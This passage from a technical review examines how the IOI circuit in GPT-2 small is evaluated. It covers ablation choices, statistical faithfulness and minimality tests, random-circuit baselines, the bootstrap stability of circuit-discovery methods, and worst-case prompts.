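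In a second experiment, he also restricted the MLP layers. Inside the circuit, he kept only the direct interactions between heads, and he let the name movers' keys and values depend only on the first MLP layer at the two names. The score fell to 22%.

Variengien gives two reasons for the gap between 87% and 50%. Resampling does more damage than averaging here, and causal scrubbing selects paths, whereas the original test selected nodes. For example, the original test let a name mover read the induction heads' correct output directly, but causal scrubbing blocks that path because, in the proposed circuit, this information should arrive through the S-inhibition heads.

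The first reason agrees with what Miller and colleagues found for nodes. The second fits their results less well, because restricting the connections raised their score instead of lowering it. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from testing paths, because the two experiments differ in several ways. For example, Variengien's replacement sentences still repeated a name, unlike ABC sentences.

He concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths also matter and have no short description. The result made him less confident in the explanation, but he didn't strongly doubt the paper's claims. That seems fair given a score of 50%, though the score rules out the stronger claim that the proposed connections alone carry nearly all the information the model uses.

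### When the replacement itself does the damage

Some replacements disrupt the model so much that the result says little about the circuit. Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John" in IOI sentences and then restored one head at a time to see which heads brought the right answer back. In one version they replaced "John" with "Mary", and in another they added large random noise to the token's vector. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the right name as the measure, the results were:

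| Class of head | Detected with a swapped name | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Every head the two methods detected belongs to the published circuit, so the methods differ only in which of the circuit's heads they miss. Both missed most of the name movers, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to also use path patching and manual inspection.

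Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate-token head, appear to hurt performance, and the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise gives the early layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, and that this breaks the mechanism under study. They describe their evidence as tentative but recommend swapping tokens instead, because the altered sentence is still an ordinary one.

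Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Suppose an experimenter replaces a name mover's output with its output on a sentence about Gary. The model loses the information that the answer is Mary, which they call deletion. It also receives false information about Gary, which they call spoofing. Only deletion measures how much the model needs the head, so they look for the constant that does the least damage:

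$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's output on sentence $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when component $A$ always has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities. The researchers find $a^*$ by starting from the component's average value and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss.

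No replacement that is independent of the sentence can have a lower expected loss than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, and $a^*$ is by definition the constant with the lowest expected loss. Resampling from an unrelated sentence draws a value at random, so its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for many constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

On IOI, optimal ablation of the median component raised the loss 11% as much as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this account, most of the damage measured by the usual methods comes from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later components.

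The choice of ablation method also changes how good the published circuit looks. Li and Janson compared it with circuits that an algorithm had optimised separately for each method. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the published one. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, their method, because the published circuit came from a careful manual study of the model and presumably contains the important parts.

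That argument assumes the circuit is good, so it can't be evidence for the circuit. Optimal ablation is also the most lenient of these tests, because it fits the constants to the task and to the circuit being tested. A good score is therefore weaker evidence for the circuit than a good score under resampling, but a bad score is stronger evidence against it, because a poor choice of constant can't explain the result.

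### How circuit size depends on the threshold

Researchers also compare circuits by size, usually by counting how many edges a model needs to reach a chosen faithfulness. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text. One copy had ordinary training, and the other also had to cope with small disturbances to its token vectors that were designed to cause errors. Both still completed more than 99% of IOI sentences correctly. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 edges of each model by estimated importance and kept more of them until the circuit reached each threshold:

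| Faithfulness required | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, and the other model has the smaller circuit at 90% and above. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so small differences may appear as ties, but the gaps at 90% and above are too large to result from the spacing between those sizes. The gaps also appeared when Elimadi repeated the experiment with different training text.

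Elimadi doesn't regard a subgraph that scores below 85% as a faithful circuit, which excludes the reversal at 70%. Circuit size still depends heavily on the threshold, though. As the threshold rises from 85% to 95%, the ordinary model's circuit grows sixteenfold, to about half of all its edges. A claim that one model does IOI with a smaller circuit than another therefore needs a stated threshold, and preferably results at several.

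### Unreliable scores or different questions

These results could be a reason to distrust faithfulness scores altogether. If the same circuit can score 50%, 87% or nearly 150% depending on the test, a researcher could choose the test that gives the most favorable score, or stop at the first one that gives an acceptable score. Miller and colleagues warn that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges, and so to propose a different algorithm.

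The other response, which Miller and colleagues favour, is that "The ablation partly determines the task". Under zero ablation, the circuit has to make the model predict a name and also choose which one, whereas under mean ablation over ABC sentences it only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues argue that even the correct circuit depends on the ablation, and support this with a tiny model whose program they know. A reader of their post pointed out that mean ablation over general web text should behave much like zero ablation, and they agreed. Researchers making a claim about a circuit therefore have to state which dataset they averaged over as well as which ablation method they used.

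This second view explains many of the disagreements. Ablating nodes tests which heads matter, while ablating edges tests how they are connected. Averaging over ABC sentences tests whether the circuit works when the other heads are uninformative, and resampling tests whether it still works when they carry misleading details. The two averaging formulas and the different thresholds also correspond to different claims. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applies this caution. It used fewer examples for its slowest search method, and because faithfulness depends on sample size, it compares only the order of results across methods, not their absolute values.

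Wang and colleagues specified the circuit's edges and positions, so the right test of their full claim is to test those edges at those positions. A score near 150% on that test means that the specified circuit doesn't match the model. The 87% score supports only the weaker claim that these heads, with all their outgoing connections and the MLP layers intact, recover most of the average preference for the right name.

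Some conclusions also hold when the ablation method changes. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup name movers using zeros, means, resampled values and random noise as replacements. Their method scored 94–97% at ranking true backups above other heads with every replacement, while ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored only 60% with zeros and 75% with means. Repeating a test with several replacements can therefore show whether a result depends on the choice of replacement.

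Score differences caused by the size of the averaging set are harder to explain as answers to different questions. Sets of four and a hundred sentences are both meant to estimate the same average, so if they give different scores, the smaller set gives a worse estimate. Score differences caused by name order aren't answers to different questions either, because Wang and colleagues proposed one circuit for both orders and the ablation was the same.

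The choice of ablation also cannot explain the spread over prompts, which appears even when every choice is fixed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that this spread is mostly harmless. They show that, for circuits found by automatic methods, the worst scores tend to occur where the full model's effect is small, so dividing by that effect inflates an ordinary error. This probably explains the scores above 10,000%.

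It is less convincing as an explanation for the whole spread, because the logit difference, which involves no division, also varied widely in Variengien's first experiment. Its standard deviation across sentences was 2.1, larger than its average of 1.85. In the intact model, the standard deviation was only about 30% of the average. Some of the extra variation must come from the randomly chosen replacement sentences, but he suspected that different names also activate different structures in the model.

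When Wu and colleagues identified the important edges separately for each prompt, they also found that GPT-2 small relied on different circuits for different IOI templates. Wang and colleagues found the published circuit by averaging over 15 templates, so it may combine parts of several circuits, in which case no choice of ablation would make it accurately describe how the model processes each sentence.

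## Statistical hypothesis tests on both circuits

A faithfulness score is easier to judge if researchers know what a worthless circuit would score and how much of the result is due to chance. Wang and colleagues had no reference point like this for their three criteria, so Shi and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests. In these tests, researchers provisionally assume a null hypothesis and calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if that hypothesis were true. They reject the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, here 5%.

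Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two belong to small transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. The other four are the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small and a "docstring" circuit in a small four-layer model. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function. They ablated edges instead of whole heads, replacing the edges' values with zeros for the induction circuit and with values from a sentence with different names for the IOI circuit.

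### Three strict tests

The equivalence test starts from the idea that if a circuit is as good as the model, each should outscore the other about half the time. For each input, let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the model's. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

so the circuit may win on anything between 40% and 60% of inputs. The statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and one half. With 100 inputs, researchers would reject the null hypothesis if the circuit won on 31 or fewer, or on 69 or more, and conclude that circuit and model are not equivalent.

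This test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the inputs and 3 below it on the rest passes. An exact copy of the model never outscores it, so the test doesn't work for one. Shi and colleagues counted the two compiled circuits as passing because their scores match the model's by design.

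The independence test concerns what remains after the circuit is removed. If the circuit does all the work, the complement's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score on that input:

$$H_0: s(\bar{C}(X)) \perp s(M(X))$$

Here $s$ is the score, $\bar{C}$ the complement, $M$ the model and $X$ a random input. Shi and colleagues measured the relationship with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects non-linear relationships. They then shuffled the model's scores, pairing each complement score with the model's score on a random input, and computed HSIC again. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real pairing. Rejecting the null hypothesis means some information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit.

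However, a complement can pass the independence test and still do the task perfectly well. One that preferred the right name by exactly 3 on every sentence would pass, because a constant is independent of everything.

In the minimality test, researchers remove one edge $e$ from the circuit and average the absolute change in the score:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x)) - s(C_{-e}(x))\big|$$

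Removing even an unnecessary edge from a circuit may change the score slightly, so Shi and colleagues needed to know how large a change to expect from such an edge. The test is meant to find the circuit's unnecessary edges, so none were known in advance, and they had to add some. They added a random path from input to output with at least one new edge, which gives an "inflated circuit" $C^I$. They then removed one of the new edges, $e^I$, and measured the change in score. They did this 10,000 times for the IOI circuit and 1,000 times for the induction circuit.

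The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's own edge usually matters more:

$$H_0: P\big(\delta(e, C) > \delta(e^I, C^I)\big) > 0.9$$

Rejecting the null hypothesis means the edge is unnecessary, and one unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail. Testing many edges would produce some rejections by chance, so Shi and colleagues divided the 5% level by the number of edges tested. In a circuit with 1,000 edges, an edge would count as unnecessary if it beat fewer than about 8,880 of the 10,000 added edges, compared with about 8,950 without the correction. The method assumes that the added paths do nothing. If some of them carry useful information, the standard is too high and useful edges can appear unnecessary.

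### Results for the six circuits

| Circuit | Equivalence: inputs on which the circuit beat the model | Independence: p-value | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, both programs | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Disputed |

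According to the caption of the original results table, a tick means the researchers rejected the null hypothesis. In the main text, a tick means a pass, which must be right, because a p-value of 0.669 can't lead to a rejection. The paper is also inconsistent about the docstring circuit. The main text lists it as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added ones.

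None of the four circuits found in trained models is equivalent to its model. The IOI circuit came closest, but outperformed the model on only 24% of sentences. That result also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovered nearly 150% of the model's average preference when they mean-ablated edges, and a circuit that strong would probably outperform the model on most sentences.

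The IOI circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although all its heads had passed the version used by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads, sometimes after removing others. Shi and colleagues tested single edges with the rest of the circuit intact, so an edge that matters only when another part of the circuit fails appears unnecessary. A useful head can also have some connections that aren't useful.

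Shi and colleagues tested how much of each circuit was unnecessary by removing edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effect. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. For IOI, faithfulness sometimes improved as they removed more edges, which they link to components such as the negative name movers. The removable edges make the IOI circuit a loose description of the mechanism, but they don't show that the rest of the circuit is wrong.

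### What a pass is worth

A circuit passes each of the three strict tests if researchers fail to reject the null hypothesis. It can pass because it is good or because there are too few data to detect its faults. With only 40 inputs, for example, a circuit could do worse than the model on 29 of them and still pass the equivalence test. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real fault, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the power of the equivalence or independence tests.

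This matters most for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test. Its data consisted of 40 sequences of 300 tokens. If each sequence counts as one observation, even an ordinary correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 slightly more than half the time. The measured HSIC values also don't suggest that the induction circuit's complement retained unusually little information, though values from different tasks aren't directly comparable. HSIC was 0.001 for both the induction circuit and the IOI circuit, which failed, and it rounded to 0.000 for the greater-than circuit, which also failed.

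When researchers draw a conclusion from a test that fails to reject the null hypothesis, they can report the test's power to show how large an effect it would probably have detected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found no reliable evidence that circuits extracted from sequences of rare or common words specialise in those words. Its test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and was more likely to miss a smaller one.

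The induction circuit also had advantages in these tests. It comes from a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, which has far fewer components than GPT-2 small in which a mechanism outside the circuit could go unnoticed. Conmy and colleagues found the circuit in their work on ACDC, an algorithm that repeatedly removes edges whose ablation barely changes the output. If ACDC selected the circuit's edges, the circuit was more likely to pass the minimality test, because the search had already removed the edges most likely to fail it.

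The result also does not show that the textbook account of induction is correct. That account recovered only 35% of the loss difference under causal scrubbing. Shi and colleagues tested a set of edges, whereas the textbook account also specifies what information travels along them. A set of edges can contain everything needed for the task even if researchers are wrong about what those edges carry.

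The failures are firmer evidence, but with enough data a test can detect a difference too small to matter. The IOI circuit's p-value of 0.01 on independence is good evidence that something relevant remains outside the circuit, but it doesn't measure how much. Its 24% on equivalence is far from one half and would be hard to dismiss as too small to matter.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

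Shi and colleagues also designed two flexible tests, in which the circuit only has to do better than random circuits. They built each random circuit by sampling routes from the input to the logits and adding them until the circuit had the required number of edges.

In the sufficiency test, they ablate everything outside a circuit and measure how far its scores are from the model's. Let $F(M, C)$ be that distance, $C^*$ the proposed circuit and $C^r$ a random one. The null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit is closer to the model than fewer than 90% of random circuits are:

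$$H_0: P\big(F(M, C^*) < F(M, C^r)\big) < 0.9$$

The statistic is the number of random circuits that the proposed circuit beats. They drew 100, and if the true proportion were exactly 90%, the number of wins would follow a binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{at least } w \text{ wins}) = \sum_{k=w}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{100-k}$$

This comes to 5.8% for 95 wins and 2.4% for 96, so at the 5% level the circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100. Beating exactly 90 is consistent with the null hypothesis and so is not evidence against it. Good circuits can also fail the test. One that is truly better than 95% of random circuits would reach 96 wins only about 44% of the time, though one better than 99% would almost always do so.

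A circuit passes this test only if the null hypothesis is rejected, so too little data makes it less likely to pass. How hard the test is depends mainly on the size of the random circuits, and it is easiest when they are as small as the proposed one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, compared its circuits with random sets containing the same number of edges. At the size where the GPT-2 circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, the random sets scored about 88 percentage points lower.

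In a much harder version of the test, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so ablating a random tenth of the edges usually changed the model's scores more than ablating everything outside the IOI circuit. The greater-than circuit also passed at 90%, while the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% of the model's size.

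These sizes don't show that the IOI circuit is better than the induction circuit. A random circuit that contains the whole proposed circuit should perform about as well as the proposed circuit, and a random circuit is far more likely to contain a small circuit than a large one. Suppose, as a simplification, that each edge has an independent 90% chance of being in the random circuit. The random circuit then contains all of a 10-edge circuit 35% of the time, but all of a 100-edge circuit only 0.003% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore compared the results with the probability that a random circuit contains the proposed one. The results matched this probability better for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, even though the two circuits' sufficiency results looked similar.

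In the partial necessity test, researchers remove the proposed circuit and check whether this moves the model further from its normal scores than removing a random circuit does. The null hypothesis is that removing the proposed circuit does more damage in at most 90% of comparisons. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were the same size and used only edges outside the proposed circuit. When the random circuits could include any of the model's edges, the induction, IOI and greater-than circuits still passed, but the docstring circuit failed.

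Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger and found that, oddly, removing the proposed circuit for IOI and greater-than did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened with resampling but not with zero ablation.

The likely reason is that when only the circuit's edges carry resampled values, the rest of the model still processes the original sentence and may favour John. If an experimenter instead replaces every activation with its value on a sentence about Sarah and Jamie, the model has no information favouring Mary or John, and the logit difference should be near 0. With invented numbers, suppose that the intact model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0 and the complement −1. Removing everything lowers the score by 3.5, while removing only the circuit lowers it by 4.5. Miller and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible because they imply that the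 connections outside the IOI circuit, on balance, weaken the preference for the right name.

Shi and colleagues considered another explanation, that every edge in the circuit is essential, so removing any of them does about as much damage as removing them all. The minimality results are evidence against this. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing edges isn't enough to judge a circuit, especially under resampling, because it is sensitive to the data used for the replacements.

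Random circuits are also a weak baseline for a circuit found by searching, because the search picks edges that affect the output. The resulting circuit may beat random ones even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same search method on copies of the network with randomised weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper calls the work of Shi and colleagues the closest existing version of the testing it recommends.

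With $B$ randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 5%. The paper demonstrates the test on probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations), not on the IOI or induction circuit. Randomised networks would be a useful additional control for circuits, but they would mainly show whether the search produces convincing results even when there is no real circuit to find. A circuit could pass that test and still be the wrong one for the trained model.

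### How much the search itself varies

Shi and colleagues treat each circuit as fixed. Their p-values account for chance in the choice of inputs or random circuits, but not for the possibility that the search would have found a different circuit on different data.

A fixed circuit's score varies with the test prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimated how far apart two measurements of the same circuit's faithfulness can be when only the prompts differ. The gap was 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points on its sequence-completion tasks and generally larger on tasks that require tracking which object goes with which container. In one case it reached about 122 points because the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero.

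Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits themselves vary. They studied EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a widely used method that uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance. Scoring an edge exactly requires ablating it and running the model again, which would have to be repeated for each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A gradient measures how much the logit difference would change if an activation changed slightly, and researchers can compute the gradients for all edges together.

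A gradient at one point can be misleading if the effect isn't linear, so EAP-IG moves the input in $K$ small steps from the altered prompt to the original one and averages the gradients along the way. An edge's score is this average multiplied by the total change in its activation $a$:

$$\text{score} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ is the edge's activation at that point. Researchers average each edge's score over many prompts and build the circuit from the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value.

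Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges, for example, have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. The error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's:

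| Data for the repeated searches | GPT-2 small, IOI: overlap | Error | Llama-3.2-1B, IOI: overlap | Error | All models and tasks: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.67 | 11% | 0.39 | 66% | 0.56 |
| New datasets | 0.88 | 3% | 0.86 | 15% | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 1% | 0.88 | 16% | 0.80 |

Surprisingly, reusing the same prompts in different proportions changed the circuits more than using new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise. But resampling alone shouldn't quadruple Llama's error, so the datasets may also have differed in other ways. The high overlap under paraphrasing is also in tension with Wu and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different IOI templates. Averaging over a mixture of templates may hide those differences.

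Some of the variation comes from the model rather than the method. When Méloux and colleagues computed the edge scores exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its average. With the simpler gradient method that EAP-IG improves on, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. More accurate estimates would therefore reduce the variation, but an edge's importance would still depend on the prompt.

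The settings of the search mattered as well. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from seven configurations with a median circuit of 20 edges. The number of shared edges follows from the sizes and the index:

| Configuration | Edges | Error | Overlap with the median circuit | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, standard settings | 20 | 11% | 1.000 | 20 |
| EAP-IG, median over prompts | 20 | 11% | 1.000 | 20 |
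| EAP-IG, mean ablation | 20 | 12% | 1.000 | 20 |
| EAP-IG, separate means for each position | 21 | 14% | 0.783 | 18 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | 19 | 11% | 0.696 | 16 |
| Gradient at one point only | 12 | 10% | 0.391 | 9 |
| Steps between activations instead of inputs | 5 | 10% | 0.042 | 1 |

The last circuit shares only one edge with the median circuit, yet matches the model's answers slightly more often. The difference in size partly explains the low overlap, since a 5-edge circuit could not score above 0.25 against a 20-edge one. Still, the error rate gives no reason to prefer one circuit to the other.

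Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because circuits may also vary when there is too little data or the estimates are poor. Both of those problems are fixable in principle.

The variation may also be concentrated in minor edges. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task, produced with many combinations of data and settings, only 464 of GPT-2 small's edges appeared, and seven of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The Jaccard index gives these seven the same weight as edges that appeared once, so it could be low even if the circuits share a stable core.

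Wu and colleagues reduced the sampling variation by changing the formula. EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, even if an edge's activation hardly changes during it. Suppose that an activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first tenth of the steps, adding 1 to the logit difference for each unit, and then stays at 4, where the gradient is 0. Its true effect is 4. The average gradient is only 0.1, so EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 0.4. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step, which gives 4:

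$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

They proved that CEAP's scores rank edges correctly when the edges' effects add up, whereas EAP-IG's scores may not. They then compared the circuits each method found on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, for three tasks including IOI. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of the instability therefore comes from EAP-IG itself, and better methods can remove it.

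Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat every search on bootstrap samples, report the average overlap between the resulting circuits and the variation in error, and test other settings and other intervention strengths. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. EAP-IG's IOI circuits in GPT-2 small average 0.67, which is below that minimum. The circuits in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0, including in GPT-2, so instability isn't inevitable, although that study compared only three searches per model.

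These figures don't measure the stability of the published IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues found by hand. Circuits can also overlap highly without being informative. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits for subject-verb agreement had a perfect bootstrap index of 1.00, but with the standard settings the circuit was a single edge.

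## Testing the IOI circuit on new prompts and on the model's errors

A circuit with a good average score can still fail on individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness varies widely between prompts. Other researchers looked for the prompts on which the circuit fails worst, ran it on prompts unlike those Wang and colleagues used, and checked whether it makes the same mistakes as GPT-2 small.

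### Searching for the worst sentences

To find the largest disagreements between circuit and model, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared their full probability distributions over the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t M_t \log\frac{M_t}{C_t}$$

where $M_t$ and $C_t$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 0.6 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 9 would mean about 0.01%.

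The search consisted of random sampling. They resampled every edge outside the circuit from a sentence with three unrelated names, so each test needed a pair of sentences. In the main experiment they combined 1,000 IOI sentences with 1,000 replacement sentences in every possible way. In another they drew a million pairs in which both sentences had the same place and object:

| KL divergence for the IOI circuit | Any replacement sentence | Same place and object |
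|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 0.59 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 2.49 |
| 99.99th percentile | 12.25 | 5.34 |
| Largest | 14.64 | 8.83 |

In the worst pair in the main experiment, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and the replacement values came from "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them", a sensible ending for the replacement sentence. "Them" was the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten worst pairs, so the replacement values probably caused much of the divergence.

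Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairing by pointing out that nothing in the published explanation depends on the place or the object. But the explanation concerns the choice between two names, and a circuit can make that choice correctly while ranking "them" above both names.

The failures with matched sentences are harder to excuse because the circuit fails at the task itself. In all ten of the worst pairs listed for that experiment, the circuit's top answer was the giver's name. In one ordinary sentence, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model's top answer was "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favoured "Jacob". Such failures are rare, since 99% of the matched pairs had a divergence below 2.5.

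The largest value in a random sample is not the true worst case, but the sample can put a limit on how common bad cases are. To bound the true $p$-th percentile $x_p$, the researchers take the sample's value at a slightly higher percentile, $p+\varepsilon$, and call it $\hat{x}_p$. With $n$ independent pairs, the chance that this bound holds is

$$P(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, p) \le \lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil - 1\big)$$

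A sample of 1,049 pairs is enough for its 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. With a million matched pairs, 5.34 is almost certainly an upper bound for 99.9% of cases. The bound does not cover the other one in a thousand, which matters if someone wants to rely on the circuit for safety.

Other circuits can do much better on this test. With matched sentences, the greater-than circuit's largest divergence was 0.60, about the same as the IOI circuit's average.

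In the main experiment, many of the worst sentences involved romantic objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Four of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss and two a necklace, but the other four involved a basketball, so romantic objects can't be the whole explanation.

The object being given also affects the intact model's accuracy. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI sentences. It failed on 42 of the 45 in which someone gave "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. They counted any first word except the right name as a failure, which is much stricter than comparing two names. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% in five random samples. An internal feature associated with cryptographic keys was active on these sentences, but removing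 it did not restore the model's accuracy, so the cause remains unknown. The three-step IOI algorithm uses only the names, so it does not explain why the object matters.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues had shown that an extra mention of the recipient makes GPT-2 small less accurate, but they didn't run their circuit on those sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did. They inserted one or two short sentences about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives the drink, so that the three-step algorithm would discard both names. These are the average logit differences:

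| Sentences | Model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| One extra mention of Mary | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Two extra mentions of Mary | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model gets worse with each extra mention, while the published circuit performs almost as well as it does on ordinary sentences. So the circuit's faithfulness, measured by the simple ratio, rises from 90% to 129% and then 259%.

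Nainani and colleagues trace this to the way researchers run the circuit, and call the effect "S2 Hacking". The experimenter keeps the circuit's duplicate-token and induction heads active only at the second "John" and ablates them at the second "Mary". The circuit therefore gets no signal that "Mary" repeats too, although that repetition was supposed to make the sentences difficult. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the intact model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

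They then looked for circuits that fit the new sentences. Path patching found the same 26 heads as before. For each extra mention of Mary, they added 10 edges to the original 110 so that the previous-token and duplicate-token heads could process that mention too. The added edges make the circuit worse at the task, as expected if the model itself is worse. With two extra mentions, the gap between circuit and model shrinks from 1.95 to 0.25. With one, it shrinks only from 0.60 to 0.50, and the circuit now does worse than the model instead of better.

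Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is reasonable for the heads, which the model does seem to reuse, but not for the algorithm, because the published steps contain no rule for choosing between two repeated names. The order of the names may partly explain how GPT-2 small chooses. With one extra mention, the model's logit difference was 2.83 if Mary came first and 1.20 if John did, and previous-token head 2.2 responded more strongly to whichever name came first.

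### Circuits for different kinds of prompt

Name order also matters in ordinary IOI sentences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by working out what made each head attend where it did. Their method, ACC++, goes through the following steps:

1. Split the matrix that compares queries with keys into pairs of directions, its singular vectors. Each earlier component's contribution along each direction is a candidate signal.
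2. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight, and remove the candidates in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals count as the causes of the attention.
3. Start with the heads that directly affect the answer and repeat the procedure on the heads that sent the signals, until none are left.

This takes one run of the model and no replacement sentence. For GPT-2 small, the average IOI trace had 85 nodes and 154 edges.

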